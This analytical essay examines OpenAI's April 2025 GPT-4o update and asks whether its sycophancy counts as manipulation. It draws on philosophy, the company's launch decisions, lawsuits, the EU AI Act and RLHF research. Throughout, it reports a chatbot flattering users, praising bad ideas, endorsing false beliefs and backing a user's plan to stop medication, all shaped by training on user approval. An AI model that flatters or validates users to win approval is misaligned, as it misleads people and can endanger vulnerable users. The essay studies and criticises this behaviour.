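Susser and his co-authors suspect that such cases are failed attempts at concealment. This doesn't fit the father, who conceals nothing and gets what he wants. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer another defence of covertness. They say that an influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But the marketing expert has not agreed to the baby advertisements, and they do not coerce her, because they leave all her options open.

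Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view stops counting influence as manipulation once the victim spots it. On that view, the same gushing reply from ChatGPT would have manipulated a trusting user but merely annoyed a sceptical one. A company could then answer complaints about manipulation by telling its customers to be more alert. This is a good argument against using covertness to decide whether the *model* was manipulative, but a weaker one about who was manipulated, which Klenk treats as a separate question. The mockery is fairly good evidence that the users who mocked ChatGPT were not manipulated.

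The shared screenshots are weaker evidence about everyone else, because people post flattery that is absurd, not flattery that they believe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows how subtle sycophancy can be. In the logs it examines, 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained a reflective summary, which restates what the user has said, and a person could easily mistake that for attentive listening. Such summaries were almost as common as claims that the user had grand significance, which appeared in 37.5 per cent of messages. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who had been "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed, but later blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy for this belief and felt foolish for having trusted it, which is close to feeling tricked. Neither study is specific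 to the April update, and research on people who discuss sycophancy cannot count the people who never noticed it.

The approval signal was also hidden from users in April, but this alone should not satisfy the definition. OpenAI did not disclose the signal until 2 May, after the rollback, so users could see the praise but not what had produced it. If not knowing how a model was trained made its influence covert, nearly everything a commercial chatbot writes would be covert, including its arithmetic.

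Hidden influence is one version of a broader idea, that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a flashed message to drink Coke works without the viewer thinking about it. ChatGPT's praise didn't work that way, since users read it and could think about it. But guilt trips are manipulative and don't bypass thought so completely either, so this standard is too strict. Philosophers can loosen it by counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, but then wearing smart clothes to a job interview and showing people graphic warnings about smoking would also count.

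Klenk raises a problem that matters more for chatbots. People accept testimony from a source they consider credible without much deliberation, and this is usually harmless. A user who believes ChatGPT's praise of a business plan does the same, whether or not the praise is deserved. Whether a response bypasses reason therefore cannot distinguish flattery from an honest assessment that the user trusts.

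### A side effect of the reward

Klenk's definition of manipulation excludes purely accidental influence. People who call the April flattery a training error can try to argue that this exclusion applies because the flattery was a side effect of OpenAI's combined changes.

A footnote in Klenk's 2024 paper counts against the training-error case. It discusses a designer whose automated A/B test installs an exploitative page. Klenk writes that the influence is not accidental, because the designer aimed to have a particular effect on visitors, even though *how* the page achieved it was unintended. In April, users' approval was the effect that OpenAI had chosen to reward, and praise was a means of getting it. The praise may therefore not have been accidental in Klenk's sense, even if no one at the company wanted it.

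We can tell whether something was a means to GPT-4o's training reward or a side effect by asking whether the reward would have dropped without it. Users would presumably have given fewer thumbs-ups to the same answers without the compliments, so the compliments were a means. But if someone stopped taking medication after an approving answer, that decision added nothing to the reward, which depended only on whether the person liked the answer. Such harm was a side effect, even if it was foreseeable. False confidence in a business plan is somewhere in between, because part of the pleasure of praise comes from believing it.

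In a more careful version of the argument, the approval signal's function was to identify good answers, so it malfunctioned when it rewarded flattery. Rewarding flattery would then be a failure of the signal and not part of its function, just as an irregular heartbeat is a failure of the heart.

That may be true of the signal, but the engineers' reason for adding it does not explain the model's behavior. Suppose the scale factory asked customers to rate their scales and kept making the best-rated ones, hoping to find out which were accurate. If customers liked low readings and the scales came to read light as a result, the ratings would have failed to identify accurate scales, but the scales would still read light *because* that pleased people. Similarly, the April update could have been a training error and still have produced praise whose function was to win approval.

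The case for an accident would be stronger if the flattery had a source other than user approval. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour just by imitating their training text. GPT-4o may already have had a tendency to flatter, which the April changes brought out by weakening the primary reward signal. Approval would then explain less of the praise, and "accident" would be a fairer word for it. OpenAI's tentative explanation is consistent with this.

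### A tactful friend, a condolence and a friendly tone

Hotel receptionists also try to please people, and greetings cards and most consumer products are designed to do so. If influence is manipulative whenever it is used for its effect and not because it reveals reasons, then much ordinary kindness and commerce is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more a definition includes, the less plausible it becomes that manipulation is even presumptively wrong. Shlomo Cohen accepts this consequence in a 2025 book. He counts soothing someone's insecurities to ease a conversation as manipulation, and holds that manipulation is "not even typically bad".

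A tactful friend who has read a bad novel might start with the dialogue, which is good, and only then admit that the plot makes no sense. She chooses this order for its effect on the author, which includes helping the author take in the criticism. Klenk understands "revealing reasons" broadly enough to include this, so his definition doesn't make her a manipulator. It does make one of a friend who says "lovely" about every manuscript to keep the peace, which sounds harsh for a white lie but isn't absurd.

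*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, though its definition doesn't use the word "manipulation". It requires a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that shifts towards the cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, such as giving up independent judgement or omitting a correction the user needed. Politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy do not count by themselves. By this definition, the man who says "lovely" to everyone is a sycophant, but the woman who gets round to the plot is only being polite.

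Klenk's account has more trouble with comforting people who are grieving. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that their mother died last night, and it answers that it is very sorry and that there is no right way to feel. People mostly choose such words because they soothe, though one could say that they also reveal a reason not to feel guilty about feeling numb. A hand on the shoulder comforts without pointing to any reason. Klenk could broaden the idea of a reason to include that gesture, but it might then include flattery as well. Or he could call comfort a harmless kind of manipulation, which few mourners would accept. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into human communication, instead distinguishes empathy, which signals authentic concern, from sycophancy, which imitates it superficially. That distinction works for people, but if chatbots have no concern to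 signal, it counts against every kind word they write.

Suppose a company tests friendly and curt versions of the same answers and keeps the friendly ones because users like them better. The company wants people to enjoy the exchange, and a pleasant tone is a good reason to enjoy it. The tone reveals that reason by being pleasant, even though both versions give the same information.

Flattery is pleasant too, but it loses its value when a user learns that the chatbot calls every business plan "genius". Customers lose nothing on learning that it is friendly to everybody, and mourners lose little on learning that it offers condolences to all the bereaved. The objection therefore succeeds against Klenk's definition as he wrote it, but a narrower definition could survive if it also required the influence to depend on people mistaking it for something else. Undeserved praise that a user believed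 would meet this condition. The narrower definition is close to Noggle's idea that manipulation works through a mistake, but it does not require the manipulator to have an intention, as his does.

People who reject the word "manipulation" can still criticize a chatbot's flattery. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses ChatGPT telling a user that "your piece is stunning". It argues that whatever the program computes does not amount to a genuine aesthetic judgement that it could share with people, and that a chatbot designed to be honest should avoid such talk. This criticism applies even when the writing is stunning. Fact-checking, the usual test of honesty in AI research, does not cover such remarks.

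### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues think notions of manipulation by AI systems vary along four dimensions, and the evidence from April is much better for some than for others.

The evidence is best for incentives. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training, and the approval signal rewarded answers that users liked. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues had already warned that systems trained on human approval probably have an incentive to get it by any available means, including manipulation. Their stricter test uses a causal influence diagram, a chart of which things affect which. A system has an incentive to control something if its actions can affect its reward by way of that thing:

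answer → user's pleasure → thumbs-up → reward

Training could reward the model for manipulating users only if real users reacted to its answers during training. If OpenAI used ratings it had already collected, the model learned to write the kinds of answers that earlier users had liked. Training would then have rewarded flattery, but not changing any particular person's mind.

The mockery and the later regrets suggest that the sycophancy was covert for some users but not for others. Harm is hard to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms people overall only if they would have been better off without it. The public record from late April includes dangerous advice, but no well-documented case of someone whose life went worse because of those few days.

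Intent is the dimension with the least evidence, even though Carroll and colleagues define it without assuming that the system has a mind. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test they describe requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. GPT-4o had alternatives, and approval had raised its reward. But nobody has shown that it foresaw a thumbs-up when it wrote a compliment, or that it could tell when it had received one.

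They also mention a rough definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. If users had hated compliments, training would have produced a model that gave fewer of them, but the finished model, with its weights fixed, would have kept complimenting users. Whatever resembled intent in April therefore belonged more to the training process than to the model people talked to.

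Carroll and colleagues hesitate to leave intent out of the definition of manipulation, because the definition would then include harmful behaviour that a system stumbled on once while exploring. That concern doesn't apply to the April flattery, which was too regular. They also stress that discussing a system's intent does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

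## The case that the company, not the model, was careless

People at OpenAI chose to release the April update. Unlike a network with fixed weights, they could listen to a warning, weigh a risk and be held responsible for the decision. Someone who doubts that a chatbot can manipulate anyone may therefore still think OpenAI carelessly influenced its users through the model.

### The decision to launch

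By April 2025, OpenAI was closely watching how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries connect this to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the April update. In early 2023, the company had hired an audience-measurement firm to track usage. Turley recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product.

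After HH won the A/B test, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave it a "vibe check." A member of that team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI chose to release HH on the basis of its metrics despite these concerns.

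OpenAI gives a milder account in its postmortem of 2 May. It writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

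The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. A manager could learn almost nothing from "slightly off," but "too eager to validate the user" describes the fault for which OpenAI withdrew the model days later. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but nobody put it in the test results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date the channel, though they mention it before they describe the launch, and their sources were speaking months later, when HH's fault was well known. OpenAI wrote within days of the rollback but had an interest in making the warning sound vague. The reporters' version is somewhat more likely, because three people described the channel and a tester's complaint about a gushing tone is already close to a complaint about sycophancy.

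The two accounts also emphasise different reasons for going ahead. OpenAI mentions "positive signals" from users, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that people returned to HH more often. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's A/B tests measure both. But choosing a model because people prefer its answers sounds like a mistake about quality, while choosing it for return visits sounds more commercial. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the reporters that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return to a model because it flatters them.

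### Reckless about the means

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others without intending to lead them astray. In a 2014 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she says that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough. The manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants, even if she is unaware of that aim, and is reckless about how she does it. An example would be a fundraiser who says whatever brings in donations without considering whether it is fair to the donors.

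Baron's idea resembles Klenk's, but it requires someone with an aim, so it is easier to apply to OpenAI than to GPT-4o. OpenAI wanted people to keep coming back to ChatGPT. If those who chose HH did not care whether people came back for useful answers or for compliments, Baron's description fits them. It fits the model's most dangerous advice less well. OpenAI may have been reckless in those cases, but it did not want anyone to stop taking medication or put $30,000 into a novelty business, so it lacked the aim that Baron also requires.

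Klenk's example of a web designer who lets software choose the page is closer to what happened. In the version Klenk bases on the work of Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design, the designer only wants more sales or engagement. Klenk thinks the designer may still be acting manipulatively, because he is indifferent to how the page influences people. OpenAI similarly made many versions of GPT-4o, chose one partly based on users' reactions, and ended up with a model that flattered people, though nobody had asked for that.

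OpenAI's A/B test was also weak because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the company had used in training HH. HH could therefore be expected to do well on that measure, as it did, and OpenAI could not tell from the result whether users were rating the help or the flattery.

OpenAI was more careful than Klenk's designer in one respect. It did not let software install the winning version, and experienced staff talked to HH before anyone approved it. If the designer's fault is that he never looked at the page, OpenAI did not share that fault. But human review is a safeguard only if the company acts on what the reviewers see.

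The encyclopedia also describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. Whether this is a plausible use of the word depends on whether manipulating is more like misleading, which people can do through carelessness, or lying, which they can't. Baron and Klenk treat it as closer to misleading, while Susser and his co-authors, who require an intention, treat it as closer to lying. Someone who agrees with Susser can still criticise the launch as careless, but not as manipulative.

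### What a warning changes

Baron's word "recklessness" has a technical meaning in law. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of it but were not. A warning can turn negligence into recklessness. For example, if a colleague tells Klenk's designer that the winning page bullies its visitors, and he keeps it because sales are up, he can no longer say that he didn't know.

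Whether OpenAI was reckless thus depends on what the people who approved HH had heard. They were at most negligent about its sycophancy if they heard only that it felt slightly off, but if they heard the complaint as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report it, they knew of the risk and took it. Neither account identifies who made the decision or what they had read. Georgetown Law's brief, written by former technologists at American regulatory agencies and the Justice Department, lists among its open questions who authorised the release and what internal messages would show the company knew.

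OpenAI had also received warnings that were not about HH. It acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that these messages had alerted the company to the new behaviour. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, a chatbot's tendency to reflect its user, but had not made this work part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

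Because of these warnings, the missing test is a better reason to criticize the company than its decision to overrule the testers. A garage that knows a type of car has brake trouble should test the brakes before returning one to its owner, even if nobody complained about that particular car or the owner enjoyed the test drive. The criticism about the missing test holds whichever account of the testers' warning is right.

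American courts sometimes judge such omissions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose and sank. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Here the precaution would have been to keep the March version running for another week or two while staff tested HH for sycophancy. This would have cost OpenAI little. P and L are much harder to estimate, but ChatGPT had so many users that even a small risk to each could add up to a large expected loss. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of April's 500 million weekly users would be 350,000 people. OpenAI did not have this estimate in April, and a few days of flattery would have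 left most of these people unharmed. Even so, the formula probably favours the delay.

Georgetown Law adds circumstantial evidence of haste. It cites a Financial Times report of 10 April that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that five days later the company dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks covered by its pre-launch framework. Neither fact shows that anyone shortened the checks on HH. The framework was meant for severe dangers, and would probably have missed a chatbot that overpraised users' business plans.

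### What can be said for OpenAI

The people who approved HH had good test results on one side and some colleagues' unease on the other. If model designers grumble about most releases, a company that stopped for every grumble would never release anything. The value of their warning depends on how much more often they are uneasy about sycophantic models than about other ones:

P(unease | sycophantic) ÷ P(unease | not sycophantic)

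If this ratio is close to 1, the warning means little, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the ratio. But the same calculation for the A/B test is less favourable to the company. Users are likely to prefer a more helpful model, but they may also prefer a more flattering one, so HH's win was weak evidence against sycophancy. It showed that people liked HH, which the testers had not denied. The vibe check exists to catch what such tests miss, so the company had little reason to run it if good A/B results could override it.

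The speed of the rollback is a better defence of OpenAI. A company that cared only about return visits would have been slow to withdraw a version that produced more of them. Public ridicule also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act, so the rollback does not prove concern for users, but it is some evidence that the company was not wholly indifferent to how it retained them.

However, the version OpenAI restored complicates this defence. GG was also sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. This may have been a reasonable compromise, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT and GG had provoked less outrage. But OpenAI knew about the problem when it made this choice, so the case that it was reckless is clearer here than at the launch, because it could no longer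 call the warning vague.

OpenAI also published an unusually detailed account of its mistake. Much of the case against the launch, including the missing sycophancy test and the overruled testers, comes from the company's own admissions. Georgetown Law still complained that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The postmortem also leaves out the Slack channel. OpenAI deserves credit for its candour in May, but that doesn't change how carefully it made the decision to launch in April.

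### American courts

The plaintiffs in the lawsuits over ChatGPT can win without proving manipulation, because neither strict product liability nor negligence requires an intention to mislead. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes private suits based on familiar doctrines such as these two and wrongful death. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs have to show that the product was defective, for instance that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. Negligence concerns the maker's conduct, so evidence that it ignored warnings would matter.

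Many of the private cases are now in a single proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. It brings together suits over GPT-4o from several California counties, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) dates the coordination order to February 2026 and counts twelve cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* counts thirteen. Coordination lets the court deal with shared evidence and legal questions together, but it does not decide whether any of the claims are true.

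A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because of a related case in California's courts. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because the state case would not resolve all the claims, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible.

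The best-known deaths in these suits did not happen while HH was in use. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died on 11 April, two weeks before the release. Soelberg and his mother died in early August, according to Fortune (2025), more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but do not attribute these cases to HH.

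The April episode could still matter to some plaintiffs as evidence of notice, the legal term for a company's knowledge of a danger. OpenAI had acknowledged the safety concerns in its postmortem by 2 May 2025, so people who say ChatGPT harmed them that summer can ask what the company did with this knowledge. Raine's parents cannot use the rollback this way because their son had already died. They would need evidence of earlier warnings.

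State governments have accused OpenAI of manipulation more directly. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages.

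According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), prosecutors also accuse the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit". The April episode is better evidence of recklessness than of a plan to make ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI chose to reward approval and measure return visits, but it also had a written rule against sycophancy and withdrew its most notoriously sycophantic model within days. However, the states' complaints cover much more than April, and the states may obtain internal documents that change this assessment. Messages from Model Behavior's Slack channel would be especially useful because they could show what the team said about HH and who read it.

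OpenAI's public reply to the states is mostly about children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company cites parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and says "no system can be perfect". None of this addresses whether its models manipulated adults by agreeing with them.

In a separate Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defence would be weaker against a complaint about sycophancy, because OpenAI would only have had to foresee a general tendency in its model, which it had already told its models to avoid. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research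 at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about concerns that went back years, not HH in particular.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

European law asks about manipulation directly. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The ban was therefore in force when OpenAI released HH, although the Act's provisions on fines only began to apply that August. It forbids companies to market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if three further conditions hold:

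- The system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to have intended the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that somebody must at least have meant to use a manipulative technique. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets purposefully manipulative techniques as including those that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. It accepts that a system can use such techniques without its provider intending it to, for example by learning to game human feedback during training. This reading is close to Klenk's idea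 that a system can have an aim because of its function. However, it is not binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

On the Commission's reading, OpenAI could not avoid the ban just by showing that it never intended ChatGPT to flatter users. The other conditions would be harder for a regulator to prove. The user who proposed a soggy cereal cafe was joking, so ChatGPT's praise did not distort their decision. Encouraging someone to come off their medication is much more serious, and because the law covers harm that is reasonably likely, a regulator would not have to wait until the person fell ill. But the regulator would have to show that ChatGPT's approval had changed the person's decision, and the Reddit user who reported such an exchange said they had already made up their mind.

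## Did user approval shape the answers?

Klenk's definition depends on what explains an influence, so applying it to the April update requires evidence about why ChatGPT praised bad ideas. If it did so because praise had earned thumbs-ups, the praise fits his definition well. If the praise had another cause, such as the text the model was trained on, the case for manipulation is much weaker, even though users would have read the same words.

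### An early assessment

OpenAI's early assessment, published four days after the rollback began, was that its changes to feedback, memory and data had together weakened the primary reward signal. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so even a change that made the model flatter people by itself could still have looked good. The fault may have required all the changes together, or one of them may have caused most of it. OpenAI also doesn't explain how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal.

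Researchers usually settle such questions with an ablation, which means retraining the model without one component. Here, engineers would repeat the April training without the thumbs ratings and compare how often each version praised bad ideas. Because the three changes might interact, a full comparison would take eight models, one for each combination of changes. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings in either of its two statements on the episode.

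The two statements also leave it unclear how new the approval signal was. In the postmortem, OpenAI described it as an "additional" reward signal that the update introduced. In the first statement, OpenAI had said that it uses thumbs ratings to help teach its models to apply the Model Spec, as if this were routine. Both could be true if the company had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose examples for fine-tuning.

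### How the balance could tip

Some invented numbers show what OpenAI's explanation amounts to. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a validating one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the validating answer 0.5. The approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the approval signal 0.2, the totals are:

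candid: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

validating: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

With equal weights, the validating answer wins:

candid: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

validating: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The order flips once the primary signal's share of the total weight drops below 62.5 per cent.

Training doesn't simply pick the winner, though. In a standard idealised picture, it changes the probability of each answer according to its reward r:

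new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards reward. If β is 5 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, then after training it validates the bad plan about 33 per cent of the time with the first set of weights and about 62 per cent with equal weights.

With the primary signal alone, the rate of validation would have been 18 per cent. An approval signal with a weight of only 0.2 nearly doubles it, even though the candid answer still scores higher.

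With the same scores, two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. The starting weights are again 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for approval. If one team doubles the approval weight to 0.4, the candid answer still wins, by 0.80 to 0.76. If another team leaves approval at 0.2 but makes a change that cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.6, the candid answer also wins, by 0.56 to 0.48. If OpenAI merges both changes into one model, the validating answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

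OpenAI's account is therefore coherent. Whether anything like this happened in April depends on scores and weights that the company has not released.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proves a general result about this kind of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers train a model on a reward learned from people's judgements. The proof starts from the formula above, which describes the ideal outcome of training a model to increase reward while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point.

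Let g be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr), and both Z and the covariance are calculated over the answers the model would have given before this training. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes the model endorse more false beliefs exactly when, among the answers it was already inclined to give, the agreeable ones tend to have the higher values of exp(βr).

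Because g is either 0 or 1, the result can be rewritten as

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the share of agreeable answers at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) for agreeable and corrective answers. With equal weights in the example of the bad plan, this gives 0.25 × (33.1 − 20.1) ÷ 26.6, or about 0.12, which is the rise from 50 to 62 per cent.

If a model almost never endorses false beliefs to begin with, p is close to zero. The factor p(1 − p) is then also close to zero, and a reward for agreement has very little to amplify. So if the approval signal did a lot of harm in the April update, it probably did so by strengthening a habit that GPT-4o already had.

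The paper also traces the reward back to raters' choices between agreeable and corrective answers. A reward model that fits these choices will give agreeable answers a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeable answer, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. The sign of this average also determines whether gentle training increases or decreases sycophancy, but under harder training, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction.

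Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose nine in every ten agreeable answers each win 60 per cent of their comparisons, but the tenth is grotesque and wins only 1 per cent. Agreeable answers still win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet their average log-odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would make the model less agreeable. Even if users mildly prefer flattery, training on their approval need not make a model more flattering if they reject the worst flattery strongly enough.

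The first result holds for any reward, including one built from thumbs ratings. The second concerns comparisons between two answers, whereas a ChatGPT user usually rates one. Shapira and colleagues also expect, but don't test, that the bias will be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since someone with a misconception will tend to favour answers that repeat it. This closely fits ChatGPT, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

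The researchers did test how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Each quiz question came with a user's wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three reward models. The agreeable answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

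This supports the theory's prediction about direction. It also means the rewards favoured correction on most questions. The reward models were small. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect was in GPT-4o.

### Meta's heart reactions

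The nearest public equivalent to the retraining missing from OpenAI's statements is an experiment at Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only how much the training rewarded user approval, and then tried them on the public.

Users of Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts were more closely associated with people still using Meta AI a week or two later. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

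Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with the middle weight on hearts got 9.7 per cent more of them than the version trained without hearts, and the version with the highest weight got 28 per cent more. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. But the training changed the model's tone for everyone, making it "more positive and bubbly". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

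The model also began saying goodbye too much. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of messages from the version trained without hearts, 2.0 per cent from the middle version and 2.8 per cent from the third version. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model replied each time with a farewell and good wishes.

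This illustrates the indifference that concerns Klenk. Users who put a heart on a goodbye are probably responding to the conversation that came before it. But the model was rewarded for hearts, and farewells tended to get them, so it learned to produce the goodbye without the good conversation. Since Meta varied only one weight and assigned users at random, we can be fairly sure the approval signal caused the change.

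The study is weaker evidence about flattery, because Han and colleagues measured neither praise for bad ideas nor endorsement of false beliefs, and a cheerful tone is not the same as either. They found that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so that signal would have done little to discourage untrue praise. The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent in the middle version and by 16 per cent in the third, which is hard to reconcile with their claim to have gained the extra hearts while maintaining helpfulness.

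Another result counts against a simple analogy with the April update. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to bring conversations to a close, whereas OpenAI's testers had complained that HH was too eager to keep them going. Either training on thumbs-ups encourages different habits from training on hearts, or something other than approval made HH prolong conversations.

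### What researchers already knew

The idea that training on human approval could produce flattery was already old by April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one experiment, each model commented on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The text stayed the same, but the user sometimes claimed to have written it or to like it, and sometimes said they hadn't written it or disliked it. The models gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text or claimed it. A similar test would show whether ChatGPT judged a business plan more kindly because it was the user's own.

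The models also backed down when users questioned their answers. On 98 per cent of questions, one early Claude model wrongly said it had made a mistake when asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer.

To find out whether human judgements were responsible for sycophancy, the researchers used GPT-4 to label the differences between answers in 15,000 pairs that people had compared for Anthropic, then worked out which differences predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. When the team pushed a model's answers harder towards those that Claude 2's reward model scored highly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences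 were probably part of the cause.

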